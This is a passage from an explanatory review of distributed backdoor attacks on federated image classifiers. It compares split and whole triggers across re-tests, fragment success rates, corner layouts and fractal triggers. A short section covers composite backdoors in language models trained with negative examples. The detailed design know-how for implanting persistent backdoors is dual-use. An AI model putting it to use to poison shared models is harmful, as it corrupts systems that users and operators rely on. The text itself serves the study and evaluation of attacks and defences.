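On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, fragments now led by 5.8 points right after the attack, and they were ahead in every seed. After 100 honest rounds they trailed by 1.5 points, though results differed between seeds. On the Fashion-MNIST CNN, with two passes, fragments trailed by 30.2 and 22.0 points, again with large differences between seeds. Neither trigger therefore has a reliable advantage when pixel counts are equal. The clients holding fragments also have four times as many marked images, which favours the fragments in this comparison.

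The same runs allow a more direct check of the original claim, because the four clients in this version have, on average, as many marked images and as many trigger pixels in total as the single attacker in arm A. All four use the whole trigger, so their only remaining advantage is that they send four times as many updates, with four times the weight.

Subtracting the published averages for ResNet-18 puts these four clients at about 80.6% right after the attack, compared with 51.5% for the single attacker. Their lead is 29.1 points at that stage and 27.8 points after 100 honest rounds. On the Fashion-MNIST CNN, the same subtraction gives leads of 41.0 and 28.3 points. These groups have equal pixels, as Xie and colleagues had asked, and most of DBA's advantage over one attacker appears even without splitting the trigger into fragments.

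A likely reason is that the server gives each client's update the same weight in the average, regardless of how many marked images the client trained on. A client that marks only a few images per batch can still learn the backdoor over several passes, so spreading the same marked images over four clients adds four full-weight backdoored updates to the average instead of one.

### One attacker who injects four times

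Arm A and arm B differ in both the number of clients the attacker has and the number of updates they send, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two benefits the attacker. The staged schedule can separate these effects. Lian and colleagues partially replicated it with ResNet-18 and included a single attacker who injects the whole trigger four times, in the same rounds as the four-client groups.

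They first reproduced the kind of result that Xie and colleagues had reported. After 100 honest rounds, four clients with fragments kept 8.5 points more attack success than one attacker who injected once. The fragments were ahead in all four seeds that allow this comparison. (In the fifth, the single attacker's run broke down.)

The other arms change what this result means. Four clients with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more than the attacker who injected once, and they beat four clients with fragments in every seed, by 12.8 points on average. A single attacker who injected the whole trigger four times finished 6.1 points behind them, which puts it about 6.7 points ahead of the four clients with fragments, based on these averages.

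So under this schedule, most of the benefit comes from repeated injection, and the number of separate clients matters less. The remaining 6.1 points may come from more varied data, since the four clients put the trigger on four different sets of images. They may also be noise, because the single attacker did better than the group in at least one seed.

In their replication, Lian and colleagues ran the staged schedule only on CIFAR-10, where they reproduced a gap of 8.5 points. The best-known figures, 89% against 21%, come from MNIST, a gap of 68 points. The four injections are the obvious candidate for explaining the MNIST gap too, but confirming this would require an MNIST run in which four clients inject the whole trigger on the original schedule.

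### An earlier comparison with equal attackers

More than a year before this re-test, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had compared the two kinds of trigger with equal numbers of attackers. In this standardized benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients. The server picked clients at random over 300 rounds, and the malicious ones attacked whenever they were picked, marking 20 of the 64 images in each batch.

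The two datasets were CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters already divided by writer, so that each of its 3,550 clients holds one person's handwriting. The whole trigger was a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 4 by 4 on FEMNIST. The fragments of the split trigger added up to the same number of pixels.

The whole trigger did better on both datasets. Averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack with no defence, it reached 58.2% on CIFAR-10, against 37.8% for the split trigger. On FEMNIST it reached 65.2%, while the split trigger stayed at 0.2%, so the model had not learned the backdoor. Dao and colleagues say that this directly contradicts the findings of Xie and colleagues. Strictly speaking, the two results are compatible, because Dao and colleagues compare equal groups of attackers, while Xie and colleagues compare four attackers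 with one.

*BackFed* also measures persistence, the number of rounds after the attack during which the success rate stays above 50%. On CIFAR-10, this was 263 rounds for the whole trigger and zero for the split one. The difference is weak evidence that the split trigger's effect fades faster, because its success rate peaked at 46.1% during the attack, already below the threshold.

Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weak results to random participation. Xie and colleagues had all four attackers participate in every round of the repeated schedule. When the server picks clients at random, the fragments arrive at different times, and the attackers' updates no longer reinforce each other consistently. Dao and colleagues report that DBA became stronger and lasted longer when they restored the original participation, though they give no figures in the main text.

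The paired experiment makes that explanation doubtful, at least as the main one. Lian and colleagues also used random participation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the network in *BackFed*, and fragments were only 0.6 points behind the whole trigger at the end of the attack. When they placed all four attackers in every round, fragments were 0.5 points ahead, a change of about one point. On the MNIST CNN, fragments failed about as badly with all four attackers in every round as with random selection.

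The FEMNIST failure looks more like the failures on small networks that disappeared with longer training, since it also involves a small convolutional network and grey images of handwriting. This is only a guess, but a test with more local passes on FEMNIST could settle it. The trigger's shape may also matter, because a network may learn a solid square more or less easily than separate fragments with the same number of pixels.

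Another reason for caution is that *BackFed* reports one number per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Attacks with fragments tend either to implant the backdoor or to fail, so a single run can be very misleading. This also makes the 20-point gap on CIFAR-10 hard to compare with the much smaller one that Lian and colleagues found.

The abstract of a later version of *BackFed*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated their reported performance. The 2025 version names three attacks with errors in their code or testing, and DBA isn't one of them. It also says that most attacks wrongly add the trigger after rescaling the pixel values, when a real attacker could only alter the original picture.

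### How much weight the re-test can bear

With only five seeds, the difference would point the same way in all of them once in 16 attempts even if splitting had no effect (a p-value of 0.0625), so no single comparison in the study can reach the usual 5% threshold. Lian and colleagues therefore report ranges and the number of seeds that agree, and make no claims of statistical significance. The evidence for the resource effect is stronger than any one comparison suggests, because the effect is positive in every seed of 30 comparisons. However, these comparisons are not independent, since many of them use the same runs measured at different times.

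Lian and colleagues fixed all settings for the main experiment before they ran the five reported seeds. They planned the remaining 365 runs, which they describe as exploratory, after they knew the main results. These later runs include the equal-pixel control, the longer training on small networks, the groups of 14 attackers and the staged replication. The explanations for the CNN failures and for DBA's original result depend on these runs, but the core finding that extra attackers help a great deal while DBA's compact split helps little or hurts on CIFAR-10 does not.

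All the evidence comes from systems that average updates in the standard way, and it concerns small patches on images, except for an advantage Xie and colleagues reported on loan records. Lian and colleagues didn't test tabular data. Their paper is a preprint from November 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it.

### The case for the original comparison

A single attacker is a defensible baseline. Attackers who control several clients are a realistic threat, and someone who runs a federation may want to know how much worse four compromised clients are than one. Xie and colleagues describe DBA as a framework for assessing threats, and comparing a lone attacker with a coordinated group fits that purpose. Their result holds up in that comparison, since four clients with fragments beat one client with the whole trigger by 20 to 35 points on both CIFAR-10 networks in the paired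 experiment.

Fragments can also be worth using even if they don't raise the success rate. On ResNet-18, splitting the trigger among four clients barely lowered the success rate at the end of the attack, even though each marked image carried only a quarter of the trigger. If fragments made the malicious updates harder to detect, an attacker might accept a backdoor that fades somewhat faster.

Beyond claiming that a group of attackers is dangerous, Xie and colleagues attribute DBA's success to the way it exploits the distributed nature of federated learning, and they say their findings imply that the centralized attack is inefficient. Only a comparison with the same clients using the whole trigger can test these claims about splitting. Testing DBA alone can also underestimate the threat from a group of attackers. On VGG-11, a tester who tried only the compact split would find a success rate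 of 44.3% after 100 honest rounds, but the same four clients could have reached 60.8% by all using the whole trigger.

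## What the global model learns from the fragments

The full trigger can work even if no client used it, because the model learns each fragment separately. In DBA, the shared model learns to associate each of the four bars with "2", and an image with all four bars activates these associations together.

### How averaging combines the associations

A simple model with one weight per pixel shows why averaging preserves all four associations. It computes its score for "2" by multiplying each pixel's brightness by its weight and adding up the results. The client with the top left bar trains on images that pair this bar with the label "2", so it raises the weights of the bar's four pixels. On the other clients' images, these pixels are almost always black because handwritten digits rarely reach the corner. A black pixel has a brightness of zero and adds nothing to the score, so training on those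 images does not change its weight.

When the server averages the updates, the new model keeps a share of each malicious client's change. After one round, the weights of all 16 pixels have risen a little, although no client raised more than four of them. Under the repeated schedule, the weights rise further with each round.

In practice, a convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, and photographs have no corner that always stays black. The associations learned from different fragments can therefore interfere with each other, and training by honest clients can weaken them.

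### A toy score

A made-up score illustrates when one fragment is enough. Suppose that on an unmarked image, the correct class leads the target label by a margin m, and that each fragment adds a to the target label's score. With k fragments on the image, the model gives the target label when

k × a > m

Each fragment adds a, and the backdoor succeeds when the total exceeds m. One fragment therefore suffices when a > m, and four suffice when 4a > m. If m = 10 and a = 3, three fragments add 9 and fail, while four add 12 and succeed. If a = 11, any single fragment succeeds.

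The margin varies from image to image and is smaller for a badly written 7 that looks somewhat like a 2 than for a clear 7. The attack success rate with k fragments is then the share of test images whose margin is below k × a, so a fragment can work on some images and fail on others.

The toy score also suggests that training on a single bar pushes a above m, because the client has no other bars to help overcome the margin. A client with the whole trigger only needs 4a > m, so each bar can contribute just over a quarter of the margin. Averaging dilutes what each client has learned, so early in a split-trigger attack, a may lie between m/4 and m in the shared model. The four bars would then activate the backdoor together before any of them could do so alone.

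### Three possible outcomes

Lian and colleagues count a backdoor as implanted only if the whole trigger succeeds on at least 80% of test images. They define three ways in which a model that meets this threshold can respond to fragments.

- In necessary composition, the model needs every fragment. No incomplete set of fragments, including any three out of four, succeeds on more than 20% of images.
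- Fragments are independently effective when at least one of them reaches 80% alone.
- Partial composition covers everything in between, for example a model that responds to the whole trigger on 95% of images, to three bars on 70% and to one bar on 40%.

The second definition is loose, since one working fragment qualifies the model even if the other three do nothing. The first is very strict. In the toy score, it requires at least 80% of images to have a margin below 4a and no more than 20% to have a margin below 3a, so at least 60% must fall in the narrow band between 3a and 4a. This is unlikely unless training is designed to produce it.

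### The evidence from 2020

In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the whole trigger's success rate rose faster and was higher than any fragment's under the repeated schedule. Under the staged schedule, the whole trigger also kept working longer than any fragment after honest training resumed. The toy score would produce the same pattern, because 4a passes the margin before a does, and when honest training reduces a, the single bars stop working first.

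*DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning* describes the whole trigger's ability to succeed while some fragments have low success rates as unique to DBA. This seems too strong, because in the same experiments the single attacker's model also responded to the whole trigger and only weakly to its parts. DBA is unusual because the complete pattern was missing from the training data.

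Xie and colleagues made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that raise a network's score for a chosen class. They used images of a 4, an 8 and a 5, each shown clean, with each of the four bars alone, and with all four bars together. The model classified the clean images and all 12 single-bar images correctly, but it classified every image with the whole trigger as a 2. For the 4, the heat map highlighted the top left corner only when all four bars were present. Xie and colleagues conclude that each fragment alone is a weak attack, and take the heat maps as a sign of how stealthy DBA is.

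"DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" also examines which inputs the global model relies on, using a soft decision tree, a simpler model trained to imitate the network's predictions. Each branching point in the tree computes a weighted sum of the inputs. On MNIST, the trigger area carried much more weight in the tree after the attack than before.

For the loan records, "DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" ranked all 91 features by the size of their weights at the top of a decision tree and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100. In one test, the trigger consisted of six features that scored between 1 and 8 in the clean model. After the attack, all six had risen to between 28 and 82, which fits the idea that the model learned several separate associations. But the ranking can't show whether altering one feature would be enough to change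 a prediction or whether the model needs several.

### Success rates for fragments in 2026

Lian and colleagues tested every possible selection of the four bars: four single bars, six pairs, four sets of three, and the whole trigger. They tested two groups of 60 models, one that four clients had trained with fragments and one that the same clients had trained with the whole trigger. Each group has ten models for each combination of dataset and network, half with random and half with forced participation.

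The first three columns of numbers in the table show how the models trained on fragments were classified at the end of the attack. No model met the definition of necessary composition, so the table leaves out that class. The last two columns give the success rate of the best single fragment divided by that of the whole trigger, as a median over models in which the whole trigger worked on at least half of the images.

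| Dataset and network | Partial | A fragment works alone | Not implanted | Ratio, trained on fragments | Ratio, trained on whole trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, CNN | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
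| All | 24 | 19 | 17 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

In the models trained on fragments, the best single bar was nearly as effective as all four together. Adding the other three bars raised the success rate by a median of 13.2 percentage points. In the models trained on the whole trigger, adding them raised it by 76.0 points, and no single bar reached a success rate of 80% in any of these models.

The count of 19 models out of 60 understates how well fragments work alone, because 17 models never learned the backdoor well enough to be classified. Among the other 43, the share is 44%. The ratio is a better guide for VGG-11, which has no model in the "works alone" column even though its ratio of 0.89 is one of the highest. Its whole-trigger success averaged 75% with random participation and 87% with forced participation, so a fragment that did nine-tenths as well would usually fall short of 80%.

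The models trained on the whole trigger didn't meet the definition of necessary composition either, so its absence in the models trained on fragments is limited evidence about the effect of splitting. Of the 60 whole-trigger models, 57 showed partial composition and three had no properly implanted backdoor. Even when every marked training image contains all four bars, all four evidently aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

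A third group of 60 models supports the explanation from the toy score, that the fewer bars a client trains on, the more each bar must contribute to overcoming the margin. Each client in this group trained on two neighbouring bars, which had to overcome the margin together. The median ratio was 0.62, between 0.86 for clients with one bar and 0.19 for clients with four.

The toy score also fails to predict how quickly the backdoor fades. On both CIFAR-10 networks, the backdoor planted with fragments faded faster than one planted with the whole trigger. Under the toy score it should have faded more slowly, because if training on fragments pushes every bar past the margin, the four bars together should reach about four times the margin.

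The combined effect of the four bars is probably smaller than the sum of their separate effects. All four have the same shape and lie close together, so a convolutional network could learn a single detector for short white lines near the corner. Any one bar would then activate it, and further bars would add little. Testing the models with a bar in a position that no client used would show whether this happens.

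### Why the heat maps looked different

Both papers find that the whole trigger works better than any fragment, but the heat maps from 2020 suggest a much larger gap than the success rates from 2026.

Sample size explains part of the difference. Twelve images with single bars, used as illustrations and taken from only three digits, can't establish a success rate. Even if Xie and colleagues had picked them at random, a fragment that worked on a fifth of all images would have failed on all 12 about 7% of the time.

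A bar can also affect the model without changing its prediction. In the toy score with m = 10 and a = 3, a single bar closes almost a third of the gap, and the model still predicts "4". A heat map should show some of this effect, but software usually scales each map to its own brightest point, so a faint response in the corner can disappear next to a strong response to the digit.

The heat maps also come from early in the attack. They show the MNIST model in round 16 of the repeated schedule, six rounds after the attack began, whereas Lian and colleagues classified their models after 20 or 200 rounds of attack. If the association with each bar builds up gradually, the whole trigger could already have worked in round 16 even though the single bars did not yet.

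Timing can't fully explain, however, why the fragments stayed weaker on MNIST and Tiny-imagenet. Xie and colleagues report that the fragments' success rates were still rising on the loan data as the attack continued, but not on those two datasets.

Differences in training may explain the discrepancy. The malicious MNIST clients made ten passes at a learning rate of 0.05 in the 2020 experiments, and two passes at 0.01 with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) in the 2026 experiments. The networks also differed. The choice of measure may also contribute, because Lian and colleagues report only the best of four fragments, while Xie and colleagues plotted all four. A model that responded strongly to one fragment and weakly to the other three would look quite different in the two papers. Subset tests on a model trained with the original MNIST settings would help distinguish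 these explanations.

The 2026 rates are the better evidence on whether a single fragment can activate the backdoor, since they cover whole test sets and many models. But they come from tests of four compact bars, and other triggers may behave differently.

### Training a model to need every part

Attackers who want a backdoor that responds only to a complete trigger have to train the model to ignore partial ones. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used two trigger words, one in the instruction to a language model and one in the text it had to process. They warn that the model may learn to react to either word alone, so they added "negative" training examples, which contain only part of the trigger and keep the normal answer.

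A trigger with n parts has 2^n − 2 incomplete combinations, so two parts give two kinds of negative example and four parts give 14. The count is higher if a part can also appear in the wrong place. After training with negative examples, a version of LLaMA-7B that sorts messages by emotion gave the attacker's answer every time both trigger words were in place. Incomplete triggers produced that answer in less than 2.06% of cases.

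Other attacks on language models needed similar measures. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines a trigger word with a minimum input length and trains on all four combinations of the two conditions, only one of which gets the malicious output. The word can still dominate the weaker length signal, so the method also needs extra examples near the minimum length. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) adds a training loss term that makes single pieces of a combined trigger ineffective.

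DBA clients do the opposite and give the target label to images with a single fragment. They couldn't easily switch to negative examples. If every image with an incomplete trigger kept its correct label, at least one client would have to give the target label to images with the complete trigger, or the model would have no backdoor to learn. The trigger is split so that no client has to train on all of it.

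Training on parts of a trigger can still come fairly close to training on the whole trigger. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) hid a faint signal in the red, green or blue channel of an image. They trained a non-federated model on images that each carried one of the three signals, all with the same target label. On CIFAR-10, each signal alone produced the target label on about 25% of images, and all three together did so on 90%.

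The ratio is about 0.28, far below the 0.86 for white bars. The faint signals may have added less to the target's toy score than the bars did. A single signal succeeds 25% of the time, which is above the 20% limit in the definition of necessary composition, although Xue and colleagues say that only the complete trigger can activate the backdoor. They also don't report results for two signals together, which would probably do better than one.

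### A secret that exists only when assembled?

A fragment of a split trigger can have some effect on its own. Nguyen and colleagues write that the attacker combines the local triggers instead of using them individually to activate the backdoor. This accurately describes how the attacker uses DBA, but a reader could easily infer that the individual fragments don't work. In their survey, Xie, Hu and colleagues more accurately write that local triggers can form a "stronger" global trigger, which leaves open that each local trigger has some strength.

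Calling the trigger a shared secret fits the training data but not the models that Lian and colleagues tested. A password split between two people is useless unless they combine their parts, but in the typical model trained on fragments, one bar alone has most of the effect of all four.

An attacker may therefore need only one bar to activate the backdoor, which on MNIST means changing 4 pixels instead of 16. The attacker also has less control, because a short white line is more likely to appear by accident than a precise arrangement of four. Huang and colleagues cite the lower risk of accidental activation as a reason to use several trigger parts, but a split-trigger attack loses much of that benefit if single fragments work.

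Someone testing a defence has 15 patterns to check, and the whole trigger is only one of them. A low success rate on the whole trigger doesn't by itself mean that no fragment works. Fragments may still work after a model is repaired, but few researchers have looked for them. Among the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, only the DBA paper and a study of graph data report success rates for single fragments. None of the 15 papers in their sample that use DBA as a benchmark reports them.

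## Placement, size and data type of the fragments

Most of the evidence on single fragments comes from models that learned four short bars packed into one corner of the image. An attacker can also use longer bars or spread the bars across the picture. In non-image data, a fragment can be a few columns of a table, a piece of a graph or a moment in a recording. The choice of fragments affects whether splitting helps. On CIFAR-10, splitting a four-bar trigger doesn't help when the bars are close together, but it does when they are in the four corners. The paper that introduced the attack, however, reported that placing them in the corners fails.

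### How long the bars are

Xie and colleagues varied the size (width), position and spacing of the bars one at a time under the staged schedule, in which each client sends one scaled update. Wider bars raised attack success both right after the last injection and after further honest rounds, but beyond a certain width, extra pixels added little.

A trigger made of one-pixel bars was too small to work on MNIST, whether it was split among attackers or used whole. It consisted of four separate white dots, and when a single attacker trained on all four, the attack's success rate dropped below 10% within four rounds.

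The number of pixels can't fully explain the result, because a fragment in the standard MNIST attack also has only four pixels. Those four pixels form a line, which a convolutional network may detect more easily than four separate dots. The single attacker also injected only once, while a split-trigger attack injects four times. If shape matters this much, giving two attacks the same number of trigger pixels doesn't make their triggers equally easy to learn.

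### Over the object or beside it

To test position, Xie and colleagues moved the whole pattern diagonally from the top left towards the centre until it touched the right edge, then down that edge to the bottom corner. On MNIST, attack success fell as the pattern approached the centre and rose again as it moved away. On Tiny-imagenet, this U-shape appeared only after further honest training, and they report no U-shape for CIFAR-10.

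On MNIST, moving the bars nine pixels down and across from the top left corner lowers the reported figure after 40 honest rounds from 91.57% to 1.45%. The paper labels both numbers as accuracy on the main task, but they are almost certainly attack success rates, since a model that answered "2" to every image would still be right about 10% of the time.

Xie and colleagues explain that the middle of an image usually contains the main object, so the model needs those pixels to classify clean images, and further training soon erases a backdoor there. The simple model with one weight per pixel leads to the same conclusion. Training by honest clients does not change the weights of the black corner pixels, but pixels in the middle are white in many honest images, which cover every label from 0 to 9. A 5 or a 7 may even contain a short horizontal line where a bar would go, and honest clients then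 train the model not to associate that line with "2". A white bar can also disappear into a white pen stroke.

An attacker who edits image files can put the trigger in an empty corner, but one who uses a sticker has to put it on the object itself, such as a stop sign. The good results for corner patterns may therefore overstate how well a split trigger would work in the physical world.

### The corner layout in 2020

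The last of the three factors was the spacing between the four bars. With no gap, they merge into one solid rectangle. The attack still worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-imagenet, but the backdoor faded from the model faster, so Xie and colleagues recommend leaving some space.

On MNIST, attack success dropped sharply at medium gaps. The top left bar stays in place while the others move away from it, so at a gap of ten pixels the lower right bar covers columns 14 to 17 of row 11, close to the centre of the digit. The drop is the same position effect, caused here by one bar instead of four.

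At the largest gap, the bars sat in the four corners of the image, and attack success was low on all three image datasets, both immediately and later. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognise a pattern whose parts are so far apart because convolutions cover small neighbourhoods.

### The corner layout in 2026

Lian and colleagues tested the corners again and added the comparison missing from the earlier test. They gave the same four clients either one bar each or the whole trigger, in both layouts, with random participation and unscaled updates. The table shows the effect of splitting in percentage points, where a positive number means that fragments did better than the whole trigger.

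| Dataset and network | Compact, right after | Compact, 100 rounds later | Corners, right after | Corners, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 | −9.6 | +7.1 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 | −16.5 | +5.8 | +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | −7.0 | +6.8 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | −1.3 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
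| Fashion-MNIST, small CNN | −53.8 | −54.0 | −62.9 | −48.4 |
| MNIST, small CNN | −56.1 | −38.3 | −63.0 | −35.1 |

In the first four rows, corner fragments beat the whole trigger in every seed. (GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.) The effect also appeared on greyscale CIFAR-10, so it doesn't depend on white bars standing out against colour. On Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-18, every version of the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, which leaves no room for a difference.

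The CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18 also include an intermediate layout with the bars 8 pixels apart. After 100 honest rounds, fragments led by 3.8 points in this layout and by 16.6 points in the corner layout, but trailed by 9.6 points in the compact layout.

Moving the bars to the corners mainly helped the fragments. After 100 honest rounds, it raised their success rate from 43.6% to about 72.1%, and the whole trigger's from 53.2% to about 55.5%. When the whole trigger appeared on a quarter as many images, to equalise the number of trigger pixels, the fragments led by 29.0 points.

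Xie and colleagues may have been right that splitting the trigger can make a backdoor last longer, but the clearest evidence for this comes from a layout in which their attack failed. Given this result, the experiments with compact layouts don't show that splitting is useless in general.

Nobody knows yet why corners help. Bars in the same corner may share a detector in the network, so that training by honest clients weakens all four together, while bars in different corners may act as four separate cues for the target label. But moving the bars apart also put each one beside two edges of the image, and that position may matter more than the distance between them. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their layouts don't separate the two effects. A test could keep the bars far apart but away from the edges, or spread them along a single edge.

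The corner runs were exploratory and used five seeds each. The effect had the same direction on two networks and three datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the gain could easily change in another setting.

### Small networks again

The corner fragments in the last two rows of the table failed in runs with only two local passes. In the compact layout, fragments on the same small networks caught up with the whole trigger once the malicious clients made six passes. Lian and colleagues didn't repeat the corner runs with more training, so those failures may also be temporary.

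The Fashion-MNIST rows suggest that the network architecture matters more than the images. When malicious clients trained ResNet-18 on the same clothing images, also for two passes, it learned the corner fragments almost perfectly.

Spread-out bars also seem harder for small networks to learn when each client has all of them. Cutting the number of images with the whole trigger to a quarter lowered attack success on the Fashion-MNIST CNN by about 24 points in the compact layout and about 52 in the corners (calculated by subtraction from the published differences). This gives some support to the idea that convolutions are worse at learning patterns whose parts are far apart, at least in a network with two convolutional layers and little training.

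### Why the two corner results differ

On MNIST, the two papers don't really disagree, because corner fragments did badly on a small convolutional network in both. The conflict is over CIFAR-10, where both used a version of ResNet-18. Attack success was low in 2020, while in 2026 it was about 93% right after the attack. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| CIFAR-10 corner tests | Xie and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
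|---|---|---|
| Updates per malicious client | One, multiplied by 100 | About 20, not scaled |
| Timing | Fixed schedule | Random selection over 200 rounds |
| Server's learning rate | 0.1 | 1 |
| Malicious training | 6 passes at 0.05 | 6 passes at 0.01, with momentum |
| Honest training | 2 passes at 0.1 | 2 passes at 0.01, with momentum |
| Network | Lightweight ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Whole trigger on the same clients | Not tested | Tested |

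The 2020 explanation, that convolutions can't connect distant parts, doesn't fit the later result well, because ResNet-18 consists mainly of convolutions and still learned the corner fragments. The explanation also assumes that the model has to recognise the four bars as one pattern, but in most models trained on fragments, a single bar produces most of the backdoor's effect.

Forgetting doesn't satisfactorily explain the result either. Even if the model had forgotten the first three bars, the one the last client had just planted should have produced many successes.

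Perhaps one session of local training was too short to teach the model a new bar. An average CIFAR-10 client has 500 images and marks about 39 of them, so the model trains on a marked image roughly 230 times in six passes. In the compact layout, the fourth client receives a model that three others have already trained to react to similar lines nearby, so it needs to add only a little. When the fragments are in the corners, it may have to teach the model its bar almost from scratch. Each client in the 2026 runs had about 20 such sessions.

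This is a guess, and the differences in learning rate or network could matter more. No published experiment changes one of these factors at a time. Lian and colleagues have already reproduced the staged schedule for the compact layout, so the obvious next step would be to repeat it with the bars in the corners. If the attack then failed, the schedule would be the likely cause.

### Letters and glasses

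Fragments can also be letters or parts of a drawing instead of bars. Xie and colleagues split the logo "ICLR", the name of the conference where they published, among four clients, one letter each. For Tiny-imagenet, they cut a pair of drawn-on glasses into four parts and tried the glasses in white, black and purple. Under the repeated schedule, the split versions always did better than a single attacker who used the complete logo or glasses.

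These tests show that the attack doesn't depend on neat rectangles. They can't show that splitting a logo helps, because they again compare four malicious clients with one. Testing single letters could help explain what the model learns. A network might detect four identical bars with one filter, but detecting an I, a C, an L and an R that way would be harder. If single letters activated the backdoor less reliably than single bars, that would suggest that a single bar works partly because it looks like the others.

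### Fractal fragments

Several newer attacks change the pattern itself. Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, start from the premise that cutting a trigger weakens it, so the attacker has to mark more images and risks exposure. They assume that a fragment's effect on the network's internal features is at most 1/n^0.8 of the whole trigger's effect, where n is the number of fragments. With four fragments, that limit is about a third.

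Their remedy is the Koch curve, a jagged line made by replacing the middle third of a straight line with two sides of a triangle, then doing the same to each of the four resulting segments, and so on. Each quarter of the finished curve is a copy of the whole at one third the size, so a fragment should resemble the complete pattern.

In symbols, the curve D satisfies

D = φ1(D) ∪ φ2(D) ∪ φ3(D) ∪ φ4(D)

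where each φ shrinks the curve to a third and moves it into place, and two of them also rotate it by 60 degrees in opposite directions. Malicious client i gets

D_i = φ1(D; Δ_i) ∪ φ2(D; Δ_i) ∪ φ3(D; Δ_i) ∪ φ4(D; Δ_i)

where Δ_i is a random extra rotation, large early in training and small later, which is meant to hide the regularity of the pattern from detectors.

If Δ_i is zero, the two right-hand sides are identical, so the client's "fragment" is the whole curve. With a small rotation, the fragment is a slightly bent copy of that curve, and every client puts its copy in the same region of the image. As specified, this attack is closer to several clients sharing one whole trigger than to DBA. One of the paper's proofs instead defines a fragment as a single small copy, φ_i(D), but the attack algorithm takes the union of all four.

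In the main CIFAR-10 test, with ten of 100 clients malicious, Wang and colleagues report that the fractal attack had a success rate of 92.3% with 1,120 marked images, compared with 78.5% for DBA with 1,795. On ImageNet, with 15 malicious clients, the fractal attack reached 89.7% with 8,400 marked images, and they say DBA needed 13,200.

The paper's text and table disagree on the CIFAR-10 results. The text attributes the 92.3% success rate to 1,250 marked images and gives 1,120 as the number needed for 90%. The curve the paper fits to its results gives 90.5% at 1,120 and 92.8% at 1,250, so the text is probably right and the table wrong. The paper also says the attack needs only 62.4% as many marked images as DBA, which is 1,120 divided by 1,795. But DBA's success rate with 1,795 images was only 78.5%, so this ratio compares image counts for different success rates.

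The theory has similar problems. The paper calculates how much strength a fractal fragment keeps as exp(−(2 − d)/2), where d is the curve's fractal dimension, a measure of how densely it fills the plane. For the Koch curve, d is about 1.26, so the formula gives 0.69, but the paper reports 0.95. The paper also claims that a fractal fragment is 2.3 times as strong as an ordinary one, but it bases this on 16^0.22, which is about 1.8.

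CIFAR-10 images may also be too small to show a fractal. Wang and colleagues shrink the trigger to between 10% and 15% of the image's width, which is three to five pixels. Each further level of detail in a Koch curve needs three times the resolution, so a trigger this size has room for one level at most. A fractal trigger makes more sense on larger images.

The basic premise is also doubtful, because ordinary compact fragments nearly matched the whole trigger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 right after the attack. They faded faster, but that is far from a loss of two thirds. Wang and colleagues also did not test the same ten clients with an unsplit ordinary trigger, so their results can't show whether the fractal shape adds anything.

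### Matching the pattern to the network

Networks differ in how they pass a small change in the input on to later layers. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a signal past some layers unchanged, and a pattern might survive better in such a network than in a plain stack of layers. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, try to measure this. Their first quantity is the weighted sum

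SRS(f, δ) = Σ (over layers l) α_l R_l(δ)

where R_l is the sensitivity of layer l's output to the pattern δ, calculated from gradients, and α_l is a weight for that layer. Dividing the SRS for a fractal pattern by the SRS for an ordinary fixed trigger gives the structural compatibility coefficient, SCC. When it is above 1, the network responds more strongly to the fractal.

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between SCC and attack success. They conclude that an attacker with a limited budget does better to look for clients whose network structure has a high SCC than to mark more data. This advice is of little use in ordinary federated averaging, where all clients must train the same network so that the server can add up their updates, and so all have the same structure. Scores could still differ between clients because of their data, or between one federation and another.

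Wang and colleagues give larger weights to deep layers and to layers with residual or dense connections, so a network with many such layers can score high on SRS partly by definition. SCC is less affected because the same weights appear in both its numerator and denominator.

Lian and colleagues list the attack's success rate as 89.2% without a defence and 58.7% when the server adds noise. They found no evidence that the attack splits a trigger and classify it as a coordinated attack by several clients. The paper therefore provides little information about fragments, despite the word "distributed" in its title. Its general point that results for one network may not carry over to another fits the corner experiments, where the small CNNs and ResNet-18 gave opposite results.

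### Other image designs

The same research group also published a "fine-grained" attack in a 2026 preprint. Lian and colleagues describe it as combining finer trigger pieces with malicious updates that the attacker aligns with one another. Malicious clients make up 10% of the total, and the share of marked data ranges from 1% to 10%. Because the attack changes both the trigger and the updates, further tests would be needed to show that the finer pieces caused a high success rate.

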